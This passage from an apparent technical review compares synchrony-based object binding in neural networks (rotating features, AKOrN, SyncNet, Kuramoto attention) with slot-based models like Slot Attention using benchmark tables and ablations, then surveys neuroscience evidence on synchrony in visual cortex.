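Rotating features replace the circle with a sphere in n dimensions, where four or more directions can be spaced farther apart. Four directions on a circle can be at most 90 degrees from their neighbours, but in three dimensions they can all be 109.5 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. In the example above, this reduces the interference from a neighbouring object from 0.62 to 0.46.

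A space with n dimensions has n directions that are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. Including their opposites gives 2n directions, with no two closer than 90 degrees. Ten dimensions can therefore hold 20 objects at least 90 degrees apart, whereas 20 objects spaced evenly around a circle are only 18 degrees from their neighbors.

No exact formula gives the widest spacing for every number of points and dimensions, so Löwe and colleagues spread points out on spheres numerically. With enough dimensions, adding points beyond the first ten hardly reduced the smallest separation. Since rotating features had already separated ten shapes, they concluded that the method should extend to more. The result shows that the space has room for more objects, but a network may not learn to use it. Even on the ten shapes, which colour and depth made easy to separate, a network with too few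 dimensions scored only 0.34, compared with 0.96 with ten dimensions.

The 4Shapes images, which contain four white outlines, show the effect of changing only the number of dimensions. Löwe and colleagues tested rotating features with two to eight dimensions, and Touska and colleagues added tests with nine and 20 and ran the same comparison for OrthoRF, which gives each object its own axis. These are the FG-ARI scores when k-means sorts the pixels:

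| Dimensions | Rotating features | OrthoRF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.994 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.997 |

OrthoRF does worse when there are more objects than dimensions because each object can't have its own axis. Its softmax also makes all the numbers in a vector positive. In two dimensions, this confines the vectors to a quarter of the circle, so with four objects, neighboring directions can be at most 30 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. Rotating features can use the whole circle, which allows gaps of 90 degrees.

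With 20 dimensions, the score dropped to 0.71 and varied widely between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which suggests that extra dimensions made good grouping less reliable. Lack of room can't explain the drop, since a 20-dimensional space contains every arrangement that fits in six. The network still reconstructed the images well.

OrthoRF avoided this by leaving the dimensions it didn't need almost empty. With the softmax but no penalty for overlapping axes, it scored 0.998 in 20 dimensions but only 0.63 in five, so the penalty matters most when there are few spare axes.

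Pixel directions within each object also varied much less in OrthoRF. On 4Shapes, they differed from the object's average by 1 degree, compared with 17 degrees in rotating features. The average angle between objects was larger in rotating features, at 106 degrees compared with 90, but it varied much more. An average can be large even when two objects are close together, and mistakes are most likely between the closest pair.

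### Groups that the readout misses

A network can keep objects apart and still score badly if the readout doesn't recover them. For example, k-means set to find six objects can't return ten, however distinct their directions are.

Löwe and colleagues showed this by training rotating features on images of six shapes and testing them on images of two to ten. Performance was fairly stable when they gave k-means the correct number each time, but fell considerably as more objects appeared when they set the number according to the training images. Results also stayed fairly steady with agglomerative clustering, which doesn't need the number of objects because it keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are farther apart than a chosen distance. The network was the same in each test, so the k-means setting caused the decline.

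The result also depends on which layer the readout uses. In another test by Löwe and colleagues, the network's output could keep three objects apart, but its bottleneck, the compressed layer in the middle, could reliably separate only two. They trained the network to name the objects in an image from the bottleneck, then gave each output pixel the name whose direction matched best. With a digit and one shape, the named regions overlapped the true ones by 79 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for random naming. With a digit and two shapes, the overlap was 23 per cent, slightly below the 27 per cent for random naming. Yet the network still almost always named the right objects, and its output separated them with an FG-ARI of 0.87.

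In SynCx, the output also separates objects less clearly than the last hidden layer does, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues run k-means on that layer. There, each place in the image has many features, each with its own phase. Two objects can share a phase in one feature and differ in another, so the combined pattern can distinguish more objects than a single phase can. But a later unit that receives only one of those features can't use the whole pattern to tell which object the feature belongs to.

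## Does synchrony separate objects better than slots do?

So far, synchrony does not separate objects better than slots do. Slot Attention, the best-known slot network, outscores the synchrony networks on the three simple image datasets that researchers have most often used to test both. AKOrN, a synchrony network, comes close on harder images, and for a while it led on one set of photographs. A third view is that large vision networks can separate objects without slots or synchrony.

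### How Slot Attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, begin with a convolutional network that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each of which includes its position. The slots start as random vectors drawn from a single learned distribution, which keeps them from all filling with the same object. The network then repeats these steps, usually three times:

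1. It calculates a similarity score between every slot and every feature vector.
2. For each feature vector, a softmax turns its scores with the different slots into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each slot computes an average of the feature vectors, using its own weights.
4. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old value to give the new one.

In ordinary self-attention, an element's weights add up to 1 across the elements it attends to. In step 2, each feature vector's weights add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it. If one slot gets more of the vector, the others get less.

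Suppose there are two slots and two patches, one from a red circle and one from a blue square. The circle's patch scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, so its weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The square's patch scores 0 and 1, so its weights are 0.27 and 0.73. Slot A's average is then 77 per cent circle, and slot B's is 86 per cent square. In a trained network, each slot now matches its own object better, and the next round separates the objects further.

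A decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot separately, and the masks determine how much each picture contributes to each pixel. Training reduces the error in the combined picture, so it needs no labels.

Separate slot vectors do not separate objects well unless the slots compete with each other. When Locatello and colleagues replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that filled a fixed list of slots, the score fell from 98.8 to 60.4 on CLEVR and from 99.5 to 25.1 on Tetrominoes.

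### What each design makes easy

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into segregation, representation and composition. Composition means using the separated objects to reason or to build something new, and slots have a clear advantage here because each one is an ordinary vector that a later layer can use directly. Locatello and colleagues trained a classifier to list the objects in CLEVR images, one slot at a time. An answer counted as correct only if the shape, material, colour and size all matched a single object at roughly the right position. This tests feature binding more directly than scoring masks does, and Slot Attention matched or beat the best earlier method. Although the model learned from lists of properties rather than masks, its attention still divided the images into objects with an ARI of 78.

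Synchrony networks have no result as strong. The nearest equivalent is Löwe and colleagues' test of what a network's bottleneck contained, which found that it could reliably separate two objects but not three. Layers inside a synchrony network can respond to phase directly, but an ordinary classifier needs the phases to be clustered first. OrthoRF avoids clustering by using a softmax, which Touska and colleagues modelled partly on Slot Attention, to give each object its own axis. Synchrony and slot designs are therefore starting to converge.

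Synchrony's flexibility about the number of objects is less of an advantage over slots because slots are flexible too. All the slots come from the same distribution, so a user can add more after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on images of up to six objects, then ran it with 11 slots on images of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well. Spare slots held only background. The user has to choose the maximum number of slots, but synchrony networks usually need a similar choice at the readout. Miyato and colleagues set the clustering to find 11 groups in every CLEVR image, four in every Pascal VOC photograph and seven in every COCO photograph.

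Part-whole structure is harder for slots to represent. If a car fills one slot, nothing in the design marks a wheel as part of it. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues list this among several limits of slots, including that every slot has the same capacity however complicated its object is. Phases could in principle do better, for example if the parts of one car were 10 degrees apart and the next car was 120 degrees away. But FG-ARI and MBO compare a network's grouping of an image with a single flat division into objects, so a high score on either isn't evidence that the network represents parts this way.

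Both designs can represent uncertainty about which object a pixel belongs to. In rotating features, pixel directions lie further from the cluster centres where objects overlap, which Touska and colleagues regard as a useful sign that one object is hiding another. Slot masks are also graded, so a pixel can be 60 per cent in one slot and 40 per cent in another. Scoring usually discards this information by assigning each pixel to one group.

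### Simple scenes

These are FG-ARI scores out of 100. Most come from Miyato and colleagues' collection of published results, and the last row comes from Gopalakrishnan and colleagues:

| Network | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 99.5 | 91.3 | 98.8 |
| AKOrN, with shifted copies of the image | 93.1 | 87.1 | 94.6 |
| AKOrN | 88.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 |
| Rotating features | 42 | 88.8 | 66.4 |
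| SynCx | 89 | 82 | 59 |
| Complex AutoEncoder, redesigned decoder | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| Complex AutoEncoder, original | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Slot Attention's average score on Tetrominoes is slightly inflated because Locatello and colleagues excluded one of the five training runs, in which the model cut the images into stripes.

The gap between Slot Attention and the synchrony autoencoders widens when colour doesn't help separate the objects. On grey versions of CLEVR, Slot Attention scored 98.5, SynCx 45 and rotating features 22. Slot Attention can also score poorly without colour cues, reaching only 69.4 on dSprites with white shapes on a black background.

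These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the binding mechanism, because the models also differ in training and readout. Slot Attention and the synchrony autoencoders learn by reconstructing the image, while AKOrN learns by matching altered views of it. Slot Attention outputs masks, while the others need clustering. Gopalakrishnan et al. and Miyato et al. also copied Slot Attention's scores from the original paper instead of retraining it. A fair test would keep the encoder, training and readout the same and change only how the network keeps objects apart.

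The spiking network GUST easily beat a scaled-down version of Slot Attention, but that wasn't a fair test either. Slot Attention scored 69.4 on white dSprites shapes, which suggests the full version can handle small black-and-white images much better than the scaled-down one did.

### Textured scenes

The textured objects and backgrounds in CLEVRTex make it much harder for the original Slot Attention, which scores 62.4. AKOrN scores 88.5. The best slot model in Miyato and colleagues' main table scores 92.9; it is a version of Slot Attention that gives each slot its own frame of reference. Two models that start from pretrained networks score 93.1 and 94.8.

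AKOrN's score of 88.5 comes from a network with twice as many channels and twice as much training as the standard one, run on shifted copies of each image. The standard network scored 80.5 without the copies.

The ranking also depends on what changes between training and testing. When the test images had unfamiliar shapes and materials, the large AKOrN scored 87.7 and the best slot model 86.5. When the objects had textures similar to their background, AKOrN fell to 77.0, while the slot model with frames of reference scored 86.2. AKOrN therefore seems to handle new objects well but to depend more on visible differences in texture.

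### Photographs

Slots that learn from raw pixels do badly on photographs, so most recent slot models work on the features of a pretrained vision transformer such as DINO or its successors. Two of these models, SlotDiffusion and SPOT, were AKOrN's main slot-based competitors when it appeared. Newer ones also use Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures. These include GLASS, which also uses automatically written captions for guidance, and CODA, which Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*. In *Slot-RAE*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026) instead train their own generator on a vision transformer's features.

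The table gives MBO for individual objects. The AKOrN and SPOT figures come from Miyato and colleagues, and the rest from Chapin and colleagues:

| Network | Pretrained parts | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN | none | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| AKOrN, with shifted copies | none | 52.0 | 31.3 |
| SlotDiffusion | DINO | 50.4 | 31.0 |
| SPOT | DINO | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| Slot-RAE | DINOv3 | 50.1 | 32.3 |
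| CODA | DINOv2, Stable Diffusion | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| GLASS | DINOv2, Stable Diffusion, captioner | 58.9 | 40.6 |

AKOrN scored higher than the older slot models on Pascal VOC but lower on COCO, whose scenes are more cluttered. Its lead on Pascal VOC depended on the shifted copies, and without them it was level with SlotDiffusion. Even without the copies, AKOrN led clearly, with 58.2 against 55.6 for SPOT, when the scoring treated all objects of one kind as a single group. But a network scores higher on that measure by grouping two cows together, whereas binding requires keeping them separate.

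GLASS and CODA have since moved ahead on both Pascal VOC and COCO. Their advantage over AKOrN is that they use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on huge numbers of captioned images, while AKOrN was trained only on ImageNet photographs without their labels. Among the other models, AKOrN is still slightly ahead on Pascal VOC and behind SPOT on COCO. *MUFASA* (2026) has since improved SPOT by applying slots to several layers of the vision transformer, and reports a new state of the art on several benchmarks.

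Small differences in this table mean little. *SSR* (Lu and Guo, 2026) evaluated SlotDiffusion with its own set-up and reported a score of 35.2 on Pascal VOC instead of 50.4. That 15-point gap is larger than any gap between AKOrN and the best slot model. The original Slot Attention's scores, 24.6 and 24.9, appear under COCO in Miyato and colleagues' table but under Pascal VOC in Chapin and colleagues', so one table may list them under the wrong dataset.

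Slots also make mistakes that a single score can miss. Nguyen and colleagues found that slots in earlier diffusion-based models often mixed features from several objects. The full set of slots could reproduce a photograph, but a picture generated from one slot alone was distorted or meaningless. Part of the cause is the softmax in the generator, which has to distribute all of its attention among the slots even when none of them fits. CODA adds extra slots with no content to take up the excess attention. Giving each object a separate vector therefore doesn't guarantee that its features end up in the right one. Synchrony networks have the same problem when two objects drift into the same phase.

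### Does a network need either device?

Scholte and de Haan argue that vision has no binding problem. If they are right, slots and phases both solve a problem that a good enough network doesn't have. Some recent results also suggest this.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared slot models with two general-purpose segmentation models, HQES and Meta's Segment Anything (SAM). They used computer-generated scenes of scanned everyday objects, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes. FT-DINOSAUR was the strongest slot model overall:

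| Network | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: MBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: MBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models separate objects much better than the slot models, especially in crowded scenes and on outlines. However, they learned from images in which the objects were already outlined, and the slot models didn't. This difference matters a great deal for understanding how a brain or a machine could discover objects without labeled examples, but much less for an engineer who needs masks, since HQES required only about 151,000 training images.

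After obtaining a mask for each object, Rubinstein and colleagues cut the object out, for example by turning everything else grey, and ran an ordinary image encoder on the cut-out. This method does away with learned competition between slots, but it still represents each object with its own vector, which is effectively a slot.

On synthetic images with misleading backgrounds, classification was 78.5 per cent accurate with HQES masks and 71.5 per cent accurate with FT-DINOSAUR masks. Choosing which cut-out to classify remained difficult. To test the quality of the masks separately from that choice, Rubinstein and colleagues also tried a selection rule that used the correct answer, which a working system would not have.

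Large transformers are better evidence for the third view, because they aren't built with a separate container for each object. Huang and colleagues found nearly all of the binding information in the full set of patch vectors, and Lu and Guo's work suggests that self-attention helps to organise it. Lu and Guo corrected the masks of ten existing slot models using pairs of patches that a pretrained transformer's attention made more similar. The ARI over all pixels, including the background, rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 8.5 points. The transformer evidently had grouping information that the slots had missed. But in heavily textured scenes the method tended to merge different objects that looked alike, so this information isn't a complete substitute for slots.

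Two findings count against the claim that binding needs no special mechanism. Arnold found evidence that people sometimes pair colour and motion wrongly, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, the single summary vector lacked most of the binding information. A network can do without slots or phases if later layers have access to a separate vector for each location, but it needs them, or an equivalent mechanism, to represent several objects in one shared set of units.

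## How much of the benefit comes from synchrony itself?

Synchrony itself probably contributes less than you might expect from the names of these networks. Where researchers have studied the components of a synchrony network separately, much of the benefit came from repeating the same update and from turning vectors towards one another. There is little evidence that oscillation itself helps with binding. Ordinary transformers also turn vectors towards one another to some extent, so it is hard to say what would count as a network without synchrony.

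A synchrony network can differ from a standard one in three ways. Its units may be updated repeatedly with the same weights, store their states as directions that align, and keep rotating when nothing acts on them. Only the last is oscillation in the usual sense. AKOrN has all three features, and Miyato and colleagues trained versions with some of them removed.

### Taking AKOrN apart

These are FG-ARI scores on CLEVRTex, a dataset of textured objects and backgrounds. A block is a set of weights that the network applies eight times in a row. The matched network repeats ordinary self-attention.

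| Network | FG-ARI |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer with eight different layers | 46.4 |
| Matched network, one block | 65.7 |
| Matched network, two blocks | 76.3 |
| AKOrN, one block | 75.6 |
| AKOrN, two blocks | 80.5 |
| AKOrN, two blocks, no projection | 79.0 |
| AKOrN, two blocks, no projection or normalization | 66.2 |
| AKOrN, two blocks, two-dimensional oscillators | 44.6 |

The vision transformer and the one-block matched network both perform eight rounds of self-attention. The matched network, which has no oscillators, uses the same weights in every round and scores 19 points higher. A second block adds another 11 points.

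The Kuramoto update adds 10 points with one block and 4 with two. Some of this gain depends on how the network encodes each patch's position. One-block AKOrN scored 75.6 with the encoding Miyato and colleagues chose, 72.0 with a simpler one and 65.7 with a third. The matched network scored 66 to 67 with either of the first two. AKOrN leads by about 5 points when both networks use the simpler encoding.

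Removing the projection and the normalization turns the Kuramoto update into an ordinary one, which adds the change to the old vector. The score then drops from 80.5 to 66.2, and Miyato and colleagues conclude that the Kuramoto update contributes a great deal. But the matched network, which has its own normalization layers, also uses ordinary updates and scores 76.3. Most of the 14-point drop may therefore come from removing components that the rest of AKOrN was designed around.

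The same change lowered accuracy on the easier Sudoku puzzles from 100 to 59.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 54.6. Three training runs that solved nearly every puzzle and two that solved none would give those figures, so the update may help there mainly by making training reliable.

Removing only the projection hardly affected object discovery. The projection removes the part of the pull on a vector that lies along the vector, and dividing the vector by its new length already cancels most of that part. Leaving the projection out had a larger effect on other tasks, lowering accuracy from 51.7 to 45.0 per cent on the harder Sudoku puzzles and from 64.9 to 0.1 per cent on photographs under adversarial attack.

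### Does the rotation matter?

The closest thing to oscillation in AKOrN is the rotation term, which corresponds to the natural frequency. Miyato and colleagues report removing it only for Sudoku, not for object discovery, so their experiments don't show how much rotation contributes to AKOrN's binding.

On the harder Sudoku puzzles, rotation made little difference to a single run:

| How the answer was chosen | With rotation | Without rotation |
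|---|---|---|
| One run of 16 steps | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| One run of 128 steps | 51.7% | 49.6% |
| Lowest final energy among 100 runs | 74.0% | 46.8% |

The two-point difference in the second row is smaller than the variation between training runs. But in the last row, without rotation, low energy no longer indicated a correct answer, so choosing by energy was slightly worse than running the network once. Miyato and colleagues suggest that rotation stops the oscillators from getting stuck in wrong states with low energy. If so, rotation helps the network search for a solution, and a good search doesn't require groups with different phases.

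A unit with a rotation term doesn't necessarily keep rotating. A strong enough fixed input can hold it in place, much as two coupled oscillators lock to each other. Miyato and colleagues found that the states of their attention-based networks became stable after several updates.

Two-dimensional oscillators are the closest to real phases, but they did worst at both object discovery and Sudoku. They scored 44.6 on CLEVRTex, below even the vision transformer, and solved 0.3 per cent of the easier Sudoku puzzles. These networks also fitted their training data poorly, and their oscillators fluctuated from one step to the next, so the low scores are better evidence that they are hard to train than that phases can't bind features. AKOrN's success on these two tasks depends on oscillators with four or more dimensions, whose states are less like phases in a brain rhythm. AKOrN resisted adversarial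 attacks only with two-dimensional oscillators, but resistance to these attacks isn't a test of binding.

Parts of AKOrN that don't involve oscillation also affect its accuracy. In a test on small photographs, accuracy fell from 84.6 per cent to 62.9 per cent when the image was fed in only as a starting state instead of as a constant input, and to 77.8 per cent when only the step that takes the lengths of the readout's vectors was removed. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) describes AKOrN's coupling as a mixture of a generalized Kuramoto equation and the standard coupling of ordinary units. This makes it harder to attribute AKOrN's results to either one.

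### SyncNet: phase as an address

Willems and colleagues asked whether synchrony could control communication between the parts of a network. Their SyncNet answers questions about images using six modules, each with its own small recurrent network. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, and each cell of the grid gets a set of oscillators that interact as in AKOrN.
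2. The modules compete for cells. A module gets more of a cell if their phases match, and each module also learns to prefer certain parts of the image.
3. Each module now has a content vector, which describes its part of the image, and a separate phase, which is a direction in six dimensions.
4. For eight steps, the modules exchange short messages and update their contents. Their phases also change by a Kuramoto update, with couplings that depend on the contents.
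5. A seventh module, the head, receives the question but never the image. It has to get everything else from the messages, and it produces the answer.

A module receives each message multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the sender's phase and its own. A message therefore arrives in full if the phases match, disappears if they are at right angles and changes sign if they are opposite. The module then averages what it receives.

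The main test, SQOOP, shows five letters and digits and asks about two of them, for example whether the A is to the left of the 7. In the hardest version, each character that comes first in a question is paired with only one other character during training, and the test uses new pairs. Guessing scores 50 per cent. SyncNet scored 72.9 per cent, 5.1 points more than the next best network. It also scored highest with two partners per character (81.1 per cent) and with four (96.3 per cent). With eight or more, several networks did about equally well.

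SyncNet did less well on Sort-of-CLEVR, which asks about relations among up to three objects. It scored 91.9 per cent overall, while a transformer scored 93.7 and the best network 95.5. It fell furthest behind on the three-object questions, perhaps because all the information has to pass through one narrow channel.

### What happens without the phases

Willems and colleagues then interfered with the trained network without retraining it. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

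| Change | SQOOP, hardest version | Sort-of-CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the six modules' phases fixed after step 3 | −22.8 | −42.7 |
| Give every module the same phase | −24.2 | −41.9 |
| Swap the starting phases among modules | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| Swap phases and contents together | −23.2 | −31.9 |

Fixing the phases reduced accuracy on SQOOP to chance, as did removing all phase differences. On Sort-of-CLEVR, fixing the phases reduced average accuracy to about the level of a network that never receives the image, although the effect varied widely between training runs. The trained network therefore depends on how its phases change, while the phase each module starts with hardly matters. In the last row, each module still has a phase that matches its content but has to process a part of the image that another module normally handles. The result shows that the modules are specialized.

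The result is different when the network is trained without evolving phases. One version, trained from scratch, recomputed each module's direction from its content at every step and scored 70.2 per cent on the hardest SQOOP test, compared with 72.9 for the original. Another replaced the shared channel with ordinary attention between modules and scored 72.5. Willems and colleagues regard all these differences as noise, but five training runs are too few to rule out a small advantage for phase. The first version is the fairer comparison, because the second also changed which messages could reach which module.

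These findings are compatible because the parts of SyncNet adapt to one another during training. Suppose the head learns to rely on a message that becomes strong at step 6, when the sender's phase aligns with the head's. If the phases can't move, the message never reaches that strength, and the head has no other way to get the information. A network trained without evolving phases would have learned to deliver the information differently, and could have done so just as well.

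Disrupting a trained network shows what that network uses, but finding out what the task needs takes retraining. Miyato and colleagues trained each version of AKOrN separately, so their ablations show what the task needs.

Retraining also showed that other parts of the model mattered more than phase addressing. When the modules shared one recurrent network, SQOOP accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent, though the shared version also had fewer parameters. Without the learned preference for parts of the image, accuracy was exactly at chance. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with two steps and 73.0 per cent with eight. The SyncNet results are evidence that communication between modules doesn't need synchrony. But every version kept the oscillators that help divide the image among the modules, so the results don't show whether synchrony helped to form the groups.

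### Self-attention as a Kuramoto update

The version of SyncNet with ordinary attention may have done well partly because attention and synchrony are closely related. Suppose every element of a transformer is a vector xᵢ of length 1. Self-attention computes the weighted average aᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that element i gives to element j. Suppose also that the layer adds a small fraction γ of this average and then restores the length to 1:

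new xᵢ = (xᵢ + γaᵢ) / |xᵢ + γaᵢ|

When γ is small, the length on the bottom is about 1 + γ(aᵢ·xᵢ). Dividing by it gives

new xᵢ ≈ xᵢ + γ[aᵢ − (aᵢ·xᵢ)xᵢ]

The part in square brackets is AKOrN's projection. In two dimensions, each vector is an angle θ, and the sideways part of xⱼ is sin(θⱼ − θᵢ). Treating γ as a short interval of time gives

dθᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

This is the Kuramoto model with all natural frequencies set to zero and the attention weights as couplings. As in the attention version of AKOrN, the couplings change as the vectors move.

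For example, suppose one element is at 0 degrees and two others are at 30 and 90 degrees, and each similarity score is twice the cosine of the angle between the elements. The first element's attention weights are 0.53 for itself, 0.40 for the element at 30 degrees and 0.07 for the one at 90 degrees. The nearer element pulls it with a strength of 0.20 and the farther one with a strength of 0.07. With equal couplings, the farther element would pull twice as hard as the nearer one. Attention therefore draws each element mainly towards those it resembles, which tends to produce clusters.

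In *Kuramoto Attention*, Nunley (2026) credits Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues with proving that standard self-attention clusters its elements, but only in the long run. Nunley designed a layer that matches the Kuramoto coupling term exactly at every step. The layer's state consists entirely of angles, and its elements average one another's raw phases. A learned gate scales each pull and can reverse it, so phases can also repel each other.

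Nunley's network predicted Wikipedia text, one character at a time, almost as well as a transformer of the same size. With a million parameters, it needed 1.637 bits per character, compared with 1.616 for the transformer (lower is better). With five million, its median run was slightly better than the transformer's, at 1.448 against 1.452, but one poor run made its average slightly worse. So a strict form of synchrony was compatible with good performance but didn't clearly improve it.

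In this network, each element's phases closely matched those of the elements it attended to, while agreement across the whole text fell from layer to layer. Binding by synchrony similarly needs phases to agree within groups and differ between them. However, some of the local agreement is built in, because the layer gives the most weight to elements with similar phases. Nunley also did not test whether the groups corresponded to objects or to anything else that needs binding.

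*Selective Synchronization Attention* (Hays, 2026) uses the word "synchronization" more loosely. It gives each element a natural frequency and calculates attention weights from a formula for when two oscillators lock. With the formula's other constants set to 1, a pair whose frequencies differ by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.60, while a pair whose frequencies differ by 0.8 can't lock and gets a weight of 0. The network never simulates the oscillators, and a pair's weight depends on the difference between their frequencies, not their current phases. Hays measured the method's speed, its memory use and its weights before training, but not its performance on any task. A standard transformer block ran 1.6 to 3.2 times faster than one using this method.

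### Where the analogy stops

If pulling similar vectors together counts as synchrony, the matched network in the AKOrN experiments was already synchronizing to some degree, and AKOrN's lead over it would measure only the benefit of a stricter form of synchrony. This definition would also make it less surprising that transformers hold so much binding information without any phases. But it would be so broad that "binding by synchrony" would no longer name a distinctive mechanism.

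Ordinary transformers depart from the derivation in several ways. They multiply each vector by a learned matrix before averaging, and Nunley points out that the result is no longer Kuramoto coupling. In Nunley's network, replacing the raw phases with learned transformations worsened predictions by 0.25 bits per character, so the two kinds of layer aren't interchangeable. Transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each element separately, and their weights usually differ between layers, whereas a set of oscillators follows the same rule throughout.

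The simplified update also cannot keep groups apart permanently, because attention weights are always positive and so every element attracts every other. Suppose two equal groups are 90 degrees apart. If the scores are five times the cosine, the gap initially closes at less than 1 degree per unit of time, slowly enough for the groups to stay separate through many updates. If the scores equal the cosine, it initially closes at about 31 degrees. Negative couplings can hold groups apart permanently, but a transformer would have to learn something equivalent in its other weights.

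The simplified update has no natural frequencies, so nothing in it oscillates. Many transformers rotate vectors by an amount that depends on their position in the text, and Nunley interprets the rotation rates as natural frequencies. But the rotation affects only the similarity scores and is fixed for a given pair of positions, so it doesn't make the states oscillate.

For binding, the biggest difference between the Complex AutoEncoder and a transformer is what a direction represents. In the Complex AutoEncoder, a unit's phase is separate from its activity, and turning every phase by 90 degrees changes nothing important. In a transformer, a vector's direction carries its content, so turning every vector would change what the network represents. Attention may make the vectors of two patches more similar because both are red, even if they belong to different objects, whereas phase tags have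 to differ even between two identical red circles.

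## Does the brain bind features by synchrony?

The brain probably doesn't bind features by synchrony in the early visual cortex, where researchers have tested the idea most directly. Neurons there do sometimes fire in synchrony, but in most tests this had little relation to which features an animal grouped together. Supporters reply that in many of the tests, researchers looked in the wrong place or for the wrong kind of synchrony. The main rival theory, that the brain binds features by raising firing rates, has good evidence behind it, but higher firing rates can mark only one object at a time.

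### The experiment with moving bars

In 1989, Charles Gray, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer published recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised cats. V1 is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and each of its neurons responds to a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. At many sites, neurons fired in a gamma rhythm of about 40 cycles per second.

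The most striking result came from sites about 7 millimetres apart, whose receptive fields didn't overlap. Their synchrony was strongest when one long bar swept across both receptive fields, weaker when two separate bars moved across them in the same direction, and weakest when the two bars moved in opposite directions. Synchrony therefore seemed to indicate whether the neurons were responding to one object or two, as von der Malsburg's correlation theory required.

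Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, noted that the 1989 paper reported only two cases of this result. They also offered a simpler explanation. Nearby neurons in the cortex tend to fire together anyway, and a long bar could link the activity at the two sites by activating all the neurons between them, whereas two short bars leave a gap.

Later experiments from Singer's laboratory and others avoided some of these problems. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (Singer, 2021) uses as its main example a pair of overlapping contours that move in different directions. The neurons split into two groups according to which contour they preferred. Neurons synchronized to within milliseconds with others in their own group, but not with those in the other group. All of them raised their firing rates by the same amount, so the rates alone wouldn't have revealed the two groups.

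### Does synchrony explain how the brain finds a group?

Shadlen and Movshon's first objection is that the hypothesis doesn't explain how the brain works out which features belong together, even if synchrony could signal the result. In their example of a pile of overlapping arrows, two edges may line up and share a colour but belong to different arrows, while two edges of one arrow point in different directions. A neuron in V1 receives information from too small a part of the image to tell which edges belong together. Higher areas might do so and send the answer back to V1, but the known feedback connections seem too coarse to target individual neurons. Shadlen and Movshon also saw little point in sending back an answer that the higher areas already had.

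Singer's account includes a way to compute groups. Sideways connections within V1 mostly link neurons whose preferred features often occur together, such as edges that line up. Experience strengthens these connections, and they synchronize the neurons when both features are present. AKOrN's trained couplings play a similar role. Singer's mechanism answers the general objection but not the arrow example, where edges that line up must be kept apart. Singer assigns only simple grouping to V1 and leaves such cases to higher areas, where neurons respond to more complex combinations of features.

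### Can cortical neurons read synchrony?

A synchrony code is useful only if the receiving neurons can distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones. This is easy with few inputs. Shadlen and Movshon imagine ten neurons that each fire ten times a second, independently of one another. A receiving neuron that needs four spikes within 5 milliseconds would fire by chance only about once a second.

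Cortical neurons have between 3,000 and 10,000 inputs, and Shadlen and Movshon estimate that each neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it sends. If that number is 300 and the neuron fires 20 times a second, it receives 6,000 spikes a second, or an average of 30 in a 5-millisecond window. If the inputs were independent, that count would typically vary by five or six by chance, so a few synchronized spikes would be hard to notice. A 1-millisecond window would help, but most reported synchrony in the cortex is accurate only to 10 or 20 milliseconds.

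Singer, in *Cortical Dynamics*, takes the opposite view and cites evidence that synchronous inputs are especially good at making neurons fire. Which view is right depends partly on the receiving neuron. Roelfsema (2023) explains in *Solving the binding problem* that synchrony helps a neuron far from its firing threshold much more than one already close to it.

Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested whether synchrony makes signals more effective by using light to activate neurons in V1 of mice. A strong 3-millisecond pulse made the neurons fire in a synchronous burst, while a weak 100-millisecond pulse produced about the same number of spikes, but spread out. The mice detected both equally well, and pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference. Roelfsema takes this as evidence that synchrony doesn't make signals more effective, though he accepts that light activates neurons differently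 from vision. The mice also only had to detect the stimulation, whereas binding would require them to keep two sets of spikes apart, which is a harder test of timing.

Another objection is that synchrony was supposed to make combination units unnecessary, but a neuron that detects when "red" and "circle" fire together is itself a combination unit for red circles. Singer replies that the brain never has to gather the result in one neuron, because a synchronized group at one stage can activate a corresponding group at the next, all the way to the muscles.

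### When monkeys report what they see

The cats in 1989 were unconscious, so nobody could test how they grouped the bars. Shadlen and Movshon proposed an experiment in which a monkey sees overlapping arrows and must look at the opposite end of an arrow from the one that lights up. The display can place two neurons' receptive fields on the same arrow or on different ones. If synchrony binds features, it should be higher when the receptive fields are on the same arrow, and it should fail when the monkey makes a mistake.

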